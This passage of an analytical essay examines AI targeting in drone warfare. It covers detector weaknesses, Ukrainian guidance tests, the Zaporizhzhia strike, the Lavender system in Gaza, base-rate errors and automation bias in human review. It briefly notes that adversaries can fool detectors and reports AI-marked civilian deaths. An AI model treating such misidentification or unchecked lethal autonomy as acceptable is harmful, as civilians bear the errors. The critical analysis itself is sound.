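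A decoy, such as an inflatable tank or a wooden gun, makes the detector mark something that isn't a target, and the attacker loses a drone. The direct danger to civilians is small if the decoy stands in an open field but larger beside a farm. Camouflage can endanger civilians indirectly. If developers respond by training the detector on vehicles under nets and branches, or by lowering its threshold, it may start to mark a tractor under a tarpaulin as a target.

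Enemies can also study how a detector works and try to deceive it. Image changes that a person would hardly notice can alter the output of recognition software. A detector may also become less reliable when the enemy changes its behaviour. Euromaidan Press gives the example of interceptor drones trained on Russian aircraft, which might work well until Russia alters its flight patterns. Test results may therefore overstate how well a detector works a few months later.

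All these cases arise because the scene differs from the training images. Developers can collect more images, and Ukraine has an unusual supply of them. It retrained publicly available models on its own footage from the front, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Simulators can add weather, angles and places that nobody has filmed. But a simulator contains only what its makers thought to include, and footage from the front shows few school runs, weddings or markets. So a detector can get much better at finding tanks in Donetsk without anyone learning how it behaves in an ordinary town.

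### What tests have measured

The best-known comparison of software with people comes from Pentagon data on the Maven system, which Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as poor weather or visibility, its rate fell below 30 per cent. These figures are out of date, because both the models and the cameras have changed since then, and Maven runs at a headquarters, not on a small drone. A single accuracy figure also doesn't separate missed targets from objects wrongly marked as targets, and these errors have very different results.

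More recent public figures mostly concern range and hits. In September 2026 Ukraine tested modules from seven companies under the same rules, as its Ministry of Defence describes in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. (Brave1 is the government's defence technology programme.) This was the hands-off test against a moving vehicle mentioned earlier, and each drone first had to fly two kilometres. The drones were multirotors larger than ten inches and able to carry at least two kilograms. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass, and six of the seven teams did.

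This test is better evidence than a sales brochure, because the buyer set the same task for every company. It shows that several firms can now make a drone follow and hit a moving vehicle, though with only three attempts, a drone that hits half the time would have an even chance of passing. The ministry does not mention the weather, or any civilian vehicles, decoys or people near the target. A test can't measure the false positive rate unless it includes objects that the drone should leave alone. That may not matter much when a pilot has picked the vehicle, but the result is not evidence that a drone can safely pick its own target.

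### Last-mile results in Ukraine

The best evidence for autonomy comes from drones that people still aim. According to Sakharchuk, AI-guided drones were first used on a large scale in Ukraine in March 2024, but the army had lost interest by June. He said a company had sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training, units configured them badly, and soldiers concluded that guidance didn't work. Sakharchuk sells a competing product, so he has a motive to blame the kits, but other people in the same article also describe soldiers who paid for upgrades and gave up on them.

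A year later, Bondar's CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, gave a far more favourable estimate. It found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their target from between 10 and 20 per cent to around 70 or 80 per cent. Units that had needed eight or nine drones for one target now often needed one or two. These figures are consistent, since a unit needs about eight drones on average for one hit at a 12 per cent hit rate, and between one and two at 75 per cent.

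The report also gives a three- or four-fold improvement, which matches only the better piloted units, since a rise from 10 to 75 per cent would be more than seven-fold. The figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, who use or sell the technology, so they are best treated as estimates. The Fourth Law's figure for its own module is more modest, but it is also a manufacturer's claim.

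Soldiers quoted later in 2025 were less impressed. A pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that did badly with vehicles on uneven ground. CSIS had reported that the most widely used module, the VGI-9, could follow targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. It may well do that on a good road but fail on a bumpy track. Max Makarchuk, who heads AI at Brave1, said that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. He was apparently speaking of all drones, most of which lacked last-mile autonomy, so it could still have helped the drones that had it.

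Vitaliy Goncharuk, who runs a technology company and once chaired Ukraine's AI committee, argued that Russia's fibre-optic cables were a better answer to jamming than AI-based targeting, which often failed in unusual situations. This is a good objection to the idea that only autonomy can overcome jamming. A cable lets a person keep watching until impact, which also helps if a child runs into view. But it limits the drone's range, can snag, and doesn't ease the shortage of pilots.

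By September 2026 the evidence had shifted in favour of guidance software. The main complaint in 2025 had concerned moving vehicles, but nearly all the firms passed a ministry test that used them as targets. The ministry says its forces use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets. Last-mile autonomy probably makes drones hit more often, but how much more is still uncertain.

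A higher hit rate can protect civilians by reducing the number of explosives that miss. If two drones can hit a target that would otherwise take nine, seven fewer explosives come down in the wrong place. But a hit only means that the drone reached the object the pilot marked, so if the pilot marked an ambulance, a more accurate drone is more likely to hit it. Lyuba Shipovich, whose organisation Dignitas runs a Ukrainian drone project, said in 2025 that AI targeting worked best 40 to 120 kilometres away, against fixed and valuable objects such as radars. Soldiers generally avoided it at the front, where it might hit their own side.

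### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew into Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine about 14 kilometres from the front. None was transmitting radio signals. One, a cheap fixed-wing type called Molniya, dived towards a petrol station, hit a wall nearby and exploded near people who were sheltering. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student who had tried to run, died in hospital from her injuries. Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, later died of theirs.

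The New York Times investigated the strike and published its findings on 24 August. Ukrainian officials and specialists told the paper that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and that near the station its software was to choose the exact object to hit, most likely the propane tanks. Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian account of the investigation, adds that Russia had been testing AI-guided Molniya drones since May and had begun testing self-targeting on the V2U some months earlier. In Zaporizhzhia the drones had targeted petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres.

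Some of the investigators' evidence is much stronger than the rest. The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, which rules out a pilot steering by radio. Antena 3 notes that a drone without an antenna may simply follow a route to fixed coordinates, but adds that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip. Investigators had found Jetson Orin modules, small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia confirmed the type from photographs.

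The chip is weaker evidence than that argument suggests, because a drone that matches camera pictures with terrain images also needs a capable computer, even if people have fixed its target in advance. Some of the V2U tests used AI only for the last mile, and Ukrainian intelligence has found the same module in a cruise missile, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. Bondar called the module the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, which is a narrower claim than saying this drone chose its own target.

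The drone's computer provides stronger evidence. The module was unencrypted, so specialists could see the stored terrain images and read the code. The officials say the code showed which types of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. A drone flying a fixed route to fixed coordinates would not need a list of objects to attack. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the weapon as a preprogrammed tool, trained in virtual reality to follow certain objects.

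Almost everything known about the strike still comes from Ukrainian officials, the specialists who worked with them, and wreckage in Ukrainian hands. The reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a Polish report, says these came from earlier attacks, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The code has not been published. The many outlets that reported the story were repeating one investigation, so they add little evidence. In the Polish report, Bondar says the strike would be the first documented case only if the findings hold up. Ukraine gains from publicity about Russian killer robots, but the account is probably right about how the drone worked, because it is detailed and consistent and Ukraine gave reporters access to hardware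 that Nvidia could identify.

### Why the drone killed three people

The people who sent the drone put civilians at risk by choosing a petrol station in an inhabited city, whatever the software did next. If the drone had worked perfectly, it would have hit the station's propane tanks and might have killed more people. Better recognition would not have protected them, because the drone's makers seem to have wanted it to find the tanks.

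The immediate cause of the crash was most likely a failed approach. The Insider says that the drone failed to manoeuvre around a building near the station, and the other accounts agree that it hit a wall before reaching its target, differing only on whether the wall belonged to an apartment block or a building next door. Nothing reported so far suggests that the detector mistook something else for a tank. The drone may have had no software for avoiding obstacles, been slightly wrong about its position, or turned too late. Wind or a damaged wing could also explain the failure, and the published evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

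A human chose the target and the final error was probably one of steering, so the deaths are a poor example of the error that people usually fear from autonomous weapons, in which a machine mistakes a civilian for a soldier. If the operators meant to hit only the tanks, the deaths were an unintended engagement. A human pilot can also fly into a wall, but one with a working video link might have noticed people running for shelter and turned away. Autonomy removed that last chance, because this drone had no link through which anyone could stop it.

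Supporters of autonomy fairly point out that an unguided shell or a drone flying to fixed coordinates also gives nobody a chance to stop it, and that neither weapon can detect what it is about to hit. Some experts argue for this reason that future weapons should be required to carry AI. The argument works for software that can call off an attack when it detects people, but not for software whose only task is to find a propane tank. No account of the Zaporizhzhia drone mentions any function for calling off the attack.

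### Kargu-2 and the difficulty of proof

An older case from Libya makes the Zaporizhzhia case easier to assess. In March 2020, forces of the government in Tripoli pursued retreating troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. A United Nations panel wrote a year later that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive, had hunted down and attacked the troops' convoys. Because the panel said the weapons needed no data link to an operator, many newspapers reported this as the first time a robot had killed people autonomously.

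The panel's text does not go that far. It describes attacks by remotely piloted aircraft and by autonomous weapons in the same sentence, and it does not explain how the panel knew which mode the drones were in. The manufacturer, STM, replied that the drone attacks only on an operator's command. STM has an interest in saying so, but the panel published nothing that disproves it. Unlike the Zaporizhzhia investigators, the panel had no code to read. A recovered Kargu-2 shows that somebody used the drone, and its advertised functions show what it might do, but neither shows what happened on a particular day.

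The evidence for a Ukrainian case is weaker still. A June 2026 report claimed that Ukraine had tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, and that they had killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the claim as unconfirmed. It comes from Kokhanovskyy, a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry. Tom's Hardware (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody could see any video from the drones and that "everything it sees will be killed". If there was no video to watch, nobody saw the software choose a person. Bodies found afterwards would show that drones had struck there, but not whether the detector had picked out the soldiers or the drones had hit something beside them.

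A defence source told the defence information company Janes (2026) that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions against targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of these strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. By comparison, Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones of all kinds in 2024. A Janes weapons expert, cited in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), said that Ukraine can launch Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto military targets as the drones find them.

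Read literally, that describes an autonomous weapon used far more widely than anything in Zaporizhzhia. But neither source makes clear whether an operator sees the target over a link and confirms it. The defence ministry says that a human decides whether to strike. The former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, did say that Ukraine had recently tested fully autonomous drones in Crimea against fuel depots and military equipment, and that they had killed no civilians. Nobody has published an independent check of his claims either.

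It is hard to prove that a drone chose its own target, because the evidence is in its software and in what an operator did or did not do. The explosion often destroys the computer, and an army can encrypt it to hide its methods. Even readable code shows only what the drone was able to do. The V2U, for example, has a mobile-network modem through which a pilot can fly it, so the same aircraft could be under human control on one flight and choose its own target on the next. Investigators would need a record of the flight itself, showing what the detector marked, what score it gave, and whether any command arrived before the attack. Usually only the army that launched the drone could have kept such a record, and if the drone has no transmitter, the record is lost in the explosion.

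## Telling a combatant from a civilian

Most of the drones in Ukraine search for vehicles, equipment or fuel. Detecting people in video is not especially hard for software either. But a detector learns only what soldiers look like, and an army can't lawfully attack people because of how they look.

A tank is a military objective almost wherever it is, but a person's status depends on which group they belong to, what they are doing and sometimes what they intend. An army may attack enemy soldiers and the fighters of an organised armed group. It may attack civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act is direct participation if it is likely to cause military harm or to kill or injure protected people, causes that harm directly, and is designed to help one side against the other. A camera may record the act, but judging its purpose and likely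 effect usually requires facts that the image doesn't show.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns against autonomous weapons, points out that the law requires an army to treat a person as a civilian if it is unsure whether they are one. Software can apply this rule only by using a numerical score, so somebody has to decide which scores leave too much doubt to attack.

### People who look like fighters, and fighters who have stopped

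A farmer with a rifle may be guarding sheep against wolves. He loses his protection as a civilian if he fires at a patrol, but not just by carrying the rifle. A detector trained on armed men will probably mark him anyway, because his shape, posture and weapon match what it has learned to find. Soldiers nearby could watch him for an hour, ask a neighbour, or shout and see how he reacts.

A military medic wears the same uniform as the soldiers around her, travels in similar vehicles, and may carry a light weapon to defend herself and her patients. The law protects her unless she acts outside her medical role to harm the enemy. The main visible difference is an emblem, and in the camera picture described earlier, an armband ten centimetres wide that carries it fills about one pixel at 100 metres.

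A soldier who clearly shows that he wants to surrender is protected from that moment, provided he does not fight on or try to escape. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up, and its operators guided him to their lines. He was able to surrender because people were watching the drone's video. Software that has only the class "soldier" would not distinguish a man with his hands up from one who is still fighting.

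Developers could train a detector on raised hands and white cloths, which would cover the clearest cases of surrender. It would work less well for someone who crawls out of a trench with a broken arm, or drops his rifle behind a wall where the camera can't see it. Armies also have a reason to resist using such a detector, because if raised hands always stopped a drone, soldiers would raise theirs without intending to surrender. Human soldiers also misread these signals. On 15 December 2023, Israeli soldiers in Gaza City shot dead three Israeli hostages who had approached them shirtless, one with a white cloth on a stick.

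Wounded fighters are even harder to classify. The law protects a soldier whose wounds leave him unable to defend himself, but not one who is lightly hurt and still shooting. A man lying motionless in a field may be unconscious, dead, hiding or aiming. A thermal camera can show that he is warm, but not whether he could pick up a weapon.

A civilian who fights only for a time can change from a lawful target back to a protected person within hours. A shopkeeper who lays a mine at dawn may be a lawful target while he does it, but be protected from attack again by noon. Lawyers disagree about how far the period extends before and after the act. A person who takes on a lasting combat role in an armed group, however, can be attacked at any time. Camera footage of the shopkeeper at noon doesn't show what he did that morning, and a database may still label him a fighter long after he has stopped being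 one. The entry for the school in Minab was about ten years out of date, but an entry for a person can be out of date the same day.

### What the available signals leave out

A system can combine the camera picture with other information about a person, for example by using face recognition to compare it with stored faces. A correct match gives only a name, so somebody must already have established that the named person is a fighter. TRT World's *How Israeli military’s AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death* cites a Washington Post finding that Israeli forces took real-time photographs of people in their homes and matched them against a database of suspected Hamas members. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* (2026) cites a Guardian report that a military department uploaded 3.5 million photographs for face recognition in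 early 2024. It also cites a March 2024 New York Times report that face recognition in Gaza had wrongly flagged civilians as militants, and that soldiers had detained them.

A phone's data shows its location and calls, but not who is holding it, and people in a war lend phones, lose them and pass them on. Contacts are just as ambiguous, since a militant's doctor, landlord and cousins also call him. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) summarises Human Rights Watch's (2024) main worry about the digital tools that Israel uses in Gaza. Military publications described methods that could link a person to an armed group through shared chat groups or repeated changes of phone or address. All of these are also common among people who have fled their homes. A family that flees an air raid may do all three in the same week, and a program that treats them as separate evidence would count one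 event three times.

People can misread movement even after watching for a long time. In January 2021 French jets bombed a gathering in central Mali after a Reaper drone had observed the area for several days. France said it had hit about 40 armed militants. Drone Wars' *FoI challenge shows MoD claim of “thousands of cutting edge” drones* reports that it was a wedding party. UN investigators found a few armed men among about 100 civilians, so the French analysts may have identified some of the guests correctly but misjudged the gathering. France rejected the UN findings.

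Clothing helps most when both armies wear uniforms. Many armed groups don't, and civilians near a front often wear old camouflage because it is cheap and warm. Observers can also misidentify what someone is holding. In 2007 the crew of an American helicopter in Baghdad mistook a Reuters photographer's camera for a grenade launcher and killed him. Even if he had been holding a launcher, the crew would have needed to know why.

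### Unequal error rates

Recognition software also makes more mistakes with some people than with others. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify people as male or female from photographs. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women.

In December 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its tests of 189 face-recognition algorithms. Many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. False matches were also more common for women, children and old people. Some Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training pictures explain part of the gap. Some of the most accurate algorithms had hardly any gap.

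Detectors that only have to notice a person can also work better for some people than for others. In a 2023 study of eight pedestrian detectors, researchers at King's College London and elsewhere found that the detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. A weapon that is supposed to call off its attack when it detects a civilian could fail to do so because it missed a child.

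There is less evidence on disability. In 2018 Jutta Treviranus, who directs a design research centre in Toronto, described testing self-driving vehicle models on the case of a woman who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The models would have driven on and hit her. After further training on pictures of wheelchairs, they gave the same result with higher confidence, presumably because most wheelchairs move the other way. An armed drone might similarly misread an unusual gait or a crutch.

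None of these tests involved a weapon, and much of the software has improved since, so they don't show how often armed drones would make errors. They are still a good reason to ask for error rates by group, because the average rate can be low even when the rate is high among the people a weapon is most likely to encounter.

### Why a rare target produces many false alarms

Even an accurate system can mark mostly civilians if fighters are rare. Suppose software observes 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters. Its recall is 90 per cent, so it finds 90 of them. Its false positive rate is 5 per cent, so it also wrongly marks 495 of the 9,900 civilians as fighters. Of the 585 people it marks, only about 15 per cent are fighters.

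| Fighters among 10,000 people | False positive rate | Fighters marked | Civilians marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 90 | 495 | about 15% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 90 | about 50 | about 65% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 1,800 | 400 | about 82% |

Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its original value raises precision to about 65 per cent. Using the original software, unchanged, in a place with 2,000 fighters raises precision to about 82 per cent. But it still wrongly marks 400 civilians as fighters, only 95 fewer than in the original case, so high precision doesn't mean that few civilians are in danger.

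With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate, all written as fractions, the formula is:

precision = (*b* × *r*) ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The formula assumes that every person has a settled, knowable status, but the shopkeeper with the mine does not. It also treats recall and the false positive rate as fixed, but they may change when the software moves to a new place, because an area with many fighters may also have many civilians who resemble them, such as relatives, drivers and police. A single value of *f* also hides differences between groups.

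Finally, the example assumes that the software assesses each person only once. If a drone passed over the same civilians ten times, with an independent 5 per cent chance of mistaking each one for a combatant on each pass, it would misidentify about 40 per cent of them at least once. In practice the share would be lower, because some of the errors would recur on the same people. Even so, a false positive rate means little unless its publisher also gives the number of assessments per person.

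### Lavender

The best-documented attempt to classify people as combatants or civilians is Lavender, an Israeli system. In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) published testimony about it from six Israeli intelligence officers. The article appeared in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. The Guardian received the testimony in advance and ran its own report, which Ednews reposted. The two reports rely on the same officers, so they do not confirm each other.

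Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, and people decided on the strikes. The officers said it rated almost everyone in Gaza, a territory of 2.3 million people, from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Its developers gave it data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it looked for people with similar characteristics. Anyone above a chosen score became a potential target.

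The computer scientist Rainer Rehak explains the probable method in *"Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system"* (2026), an interview about a paper he wrote with the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock. The software learns from data on a few confirmed militants and a very large number of people of unknown status. If he is right, the developers had no comparable set of confirmed civilians, so they could not measure the false positive rate directly. The known militants may also have been an unrepresentative sample, since they were the ones Israeli intelligence had already noticed.

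In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the target was a man. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, sent an alert when a marked man entered his family home. The air force then bombed the house, usually at night. Two of the officers said the rules allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

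The 37,000 is a count of people marked at the system's peak, not of people killed, and the testimony doesn't establish how many of them the army attacked. According to the article copied in the AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. One officer said mass strikes on junior militants happened only in the first week or two, while another said everyone Lavender marked was put into the tracking programs some weeks later.

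### Ten per cent of whom?

Before the army approved the lists, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that it was right about 90 per cent of them. If that precision held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were marked in error. The false positive rate, which is the share of Gaza's civilians wrongly marked, would then be roughly one in 600, not 10 per cent. A rate of 5 per cent would have marked more than 100,000 civilians. Lavender may therefore have been fairly selective by ordinary standards, even though it put thousands of civilians on a list for bombing.

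The share of civilians among the dead can be much higher than Lavender's error rate. In a typical calculation, one officer said, a house held one militant and ten other people. If 100 such strikes each killed everyone at home, and Lavender was right about 90 of the 100 marked men, 90 of the 1,100 dead would be militants.

Because the sample had only 300 people, sampling error alone means the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 13 per cent, or 2,400 to 5,000 of the 37,000. A bigger problem is that the checkers tested only whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, police and civil defence. A police officer could pass that test without being a fighter. A source who worked with the data scientists said that the training data had included civil defence workers, which made people with similar phone habits more likely to be marked.

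The rating threshold for attack also changed. A senior officer said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings, and that Lavender then flagged more police and civil defence workers. A sample taken at one threshold can't give the error rate at a lower one. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reports that Israeli targeting officers were apparently content with a probability of 80 per cent. If that figure was accurate, one in five people rated at that level would have been wrongly identified.

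Checking the label also doesn't show who is carrying the phone on the night of the strike. The senior officer said most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. If the checkers relied on the same phone records as the software, they would have missed these cases.

Comparing the people killed in strikes with the list could have produced better data, but nobody did this. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a Turkish summary of later +972 reporting, says that the army recorded every marked person it killed as a terrorist. Records kept this way can't show whether any of those people were civilians marked by mistake.

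### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In their reply to the Guardian, which appears in the AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), they say they do not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. They describe Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. They say analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition, which covers members of an armed group and people who take a direct part in hostilities.

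In its reply, the IDF also says that commanders assess the expected civilian harm of each strike and call off strikes where that harm would be excessive. Most of the munitions were precision-guided. The IDF "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It blames Hamas for placing fighters and equipment among civilians, and Abraham's sources partly agreed.

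Other critics object to the evidence. Diario TI's *Qué se sabe de la tecnología que Israel usa para elegir objetivos* reports that Shlomi Ben-Meir of CAMERA, a group that monitors the media for bias against Israel, complains that nobody can identify the sources or compare their claims with particular orders and strikes. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, likewise says that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the IDF opens its systems.

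The accounts differ partly because the IDF describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did, so both may be accurate. The IDF's denial that any such predictive system exists is harder to believe. In a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained, the head of an Israeli intelligence AI centre described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

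Later reporting supports parts of the testimony. A New York Times investigation published in December 2024, based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, found that the army raised the limit on civilian deaths in planned strikes from zero to 20 on 7 October 2023. The army cut the limit to 10 on 5 November, and by late January nearly all such strikes needed special approval. The investigation is much stronger evidence for the looser rules than the testimony of two anonymous officers, but it doesn't confirm Lavender's error rate.

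Other testimony suggests that the army would have made many of these mistakes without the software. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* relays a Haaretz article in which a former intelligence officer said that untrained reservists looked for minor targets, and that anyone displaying Hamas symbols on Facebook was marked. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI. But he also recounts that when the chief of staff said the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets, Prime Minister Netanyahu replied that he didn't care about targets and told him to bring down buildings. A government with that attitude might have bombed as heavily from a worse list, though AI made it easier to find a named suspect for each house.

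### Restricting weapons to military objects

Supporters of autonomous weapons can accept all this and reply that a weapon need not look for people. Software that attacks only warships, radars or tanks doesn't have to distinguish fighters from civilians. In an area without civilians, even a poor detector can't mistake a civilian for a fighter. The worked example supports this reply, since the same software's precision rose from 15 to 82 per cent when it was used in a different place.

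The reply is convincing for the missiles and radars that older autonomous weapons attack. It also works well for tanks, though their crews can surrender, and an armoured ambulance may look much like a troop carrier. It is weak for lorries and pick-ups, because fighters and civilians drive the same models.

The drone in Zaporizhzhia was probably looking for an object, a propane tank, and it killed three people. Supporters of limiting autonomous weapons to military objects can fairly reply that they don't mean a petrol station in a city. But the limit protects civilians only if whoever loads the list of objects follows it. Even then, people may be standing beside a genuine target, and the attacker still has to weigh the harm to them under the rule of proportionality.

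It is hard to confirm that an area has no civilians in it. According to TRT World, the Washington Post described Israeli software that helped decide whether to bomb 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software compared the number of active phones with the area's usual population, and the strike could go ahead if the result was below 25 per cent. In a district of 20,000 people, that rule would allow bombing with almost 5,000 still there. Soldiers said the count also missed phones that were switched off, places with poor signal, and children, who often have no phone. People may also enter an empty area after a drone takes off and before it arrives.

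At sea or in a desert, a commander can be much surer that no civilians are present. Even there, some soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender, and a weapon that targets people would have to recognise them. A weapon that attacks only uncrewed objects doesn't have this problem, which is one reason many states and the ICRC want to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

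## What human approval adds, and when it fails

Governments often answer worries about misidentification by promising that a person will approve every attack. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 of the errors leaves 20, while one who approves everything leaves all 100. A reviewer can also add errors by overruling the software when it is right. The protection that approval gives civilians therefore depends on what the reviewer knows and can do.

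### What a real check requires

The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes an officer who receives a strike recommendation at 2.47 a.m. An ally supplied the software, which gives a confidence score of 0.94. Intelligence staff the officer has never met spent sixteen hours studying the target. The officer has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal adviser gets 30 of them. The strike goes well, but only because the officer happened to improvise a good procedure.

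To check such a recommendation properly, a person needs independent information, enough time, an understanding of the software, the authority to refuse, and a working way to stop the attack.

Independent information means evidence that doesn't come from the software or from the records it used. If the screen shows only the software's label, its score and the picture it analysed, the officer is mostly rereading the software's answer. The Cove suggests that the lawyer ask whether the target is lawful based on evidence the unit holds independently of the AI. In Minab, repeated human review failed to remove the school from the target list, partly because the correction was in a tool that wasn't linked to the database.

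Time is the easiest of these to cut. If each of 1,000 targets gets 20 minutes, the reviews take 14 people about 24 hours. At 20 seconds each, the time one Israeli officer reported for Lavender, one person can finish in under six hours. A short-staffed headquarters can approve its whole list by shortening the checks, and the signatures will look the same. Extra time does little, though, for a reviewer who has no other information to examine.

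Reviewers also need to know when the software tends to be wrong. An officer who knows that it confuses tractors with armoured vehicles in snow can check those identifications more carefully. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical radiation machine that kept stopping with error messages its operators couldn't interpret. They got used to pressing a key to continue, dozens or hundreds of times a day. During a real malfunction, one operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave repeated overdoses. The operators could have stopped the treatment, but they had no way to tell a dangerous fault from a harmless one.

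Officers need to be able to refuse a strike in practice as well as on paper. If they must justify every refusal to a superior but never an approval, they will probably refuse less often. The Cove proposes a second reviewer for riskier strikes. This may help if that person looks at the evidence before hearing the first reviewer's answer, but otherwise they may just repeat it.

Finally, the person needs a way to stop the attack after approving it, because a street that was empty at approval can be full of children ten minutes later. Stopping it requires a current picture of the target area, a working link to the weapon, and a weapon that can still turn away. A supervisor who monitors attacks without approving each one also has to understand the picture before the weapon fires.

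### Why people accept wrong advice

Even reviewers who have all this may trust the software too much, a tendency called automation bias. They may act on wrong advice (an error of commission), for example by approving a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a troop carrier, or do nothing because the software gave no warning (an error of omission).

Reliable software can make the problem worse. In a 2016 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A plausible reason is that someone who has checked 99 correct recommendations has learned to see checking as wasted effort, even though the hundredth may be wrong.

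People also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, of rejecting software that performs better than they do. In an experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that the AI's advice was 85 per cent accurate. Concern about how they appeared to others made them follow it 4.5 percentage points less often, and the answers they substituted were right only about a quarter of the time. The experiment was not military, but an officer may also worry about seeming to just obey a computer.

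### Aircraft and advisers

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military-themed experiment, which surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

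In Horowitz and Kahn's model, people who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That may be true, but the figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they are a better measure of how much people relied on the advice than of how often it misled them.

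In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original public sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent. The paper also gives rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, but these seem to include rounds with correct advice.

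Even the higher figures probably understate the danger, because they seem to include people whose first answer was already wrong and whom wrong advice couldn't mislead any further. The paper found that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, but this finding has a similar problem. It appears to count people who were right from the start and kept their answer.

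The cadets' lower rate is encouraging, and they also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain the difference but say they can't prove it. The public survey dates from 2022, before ChatGPT made many people familiar with AI's mistakes. The cadets also got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, though the researchers adjusted for this in their model.

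### A robot that guessed

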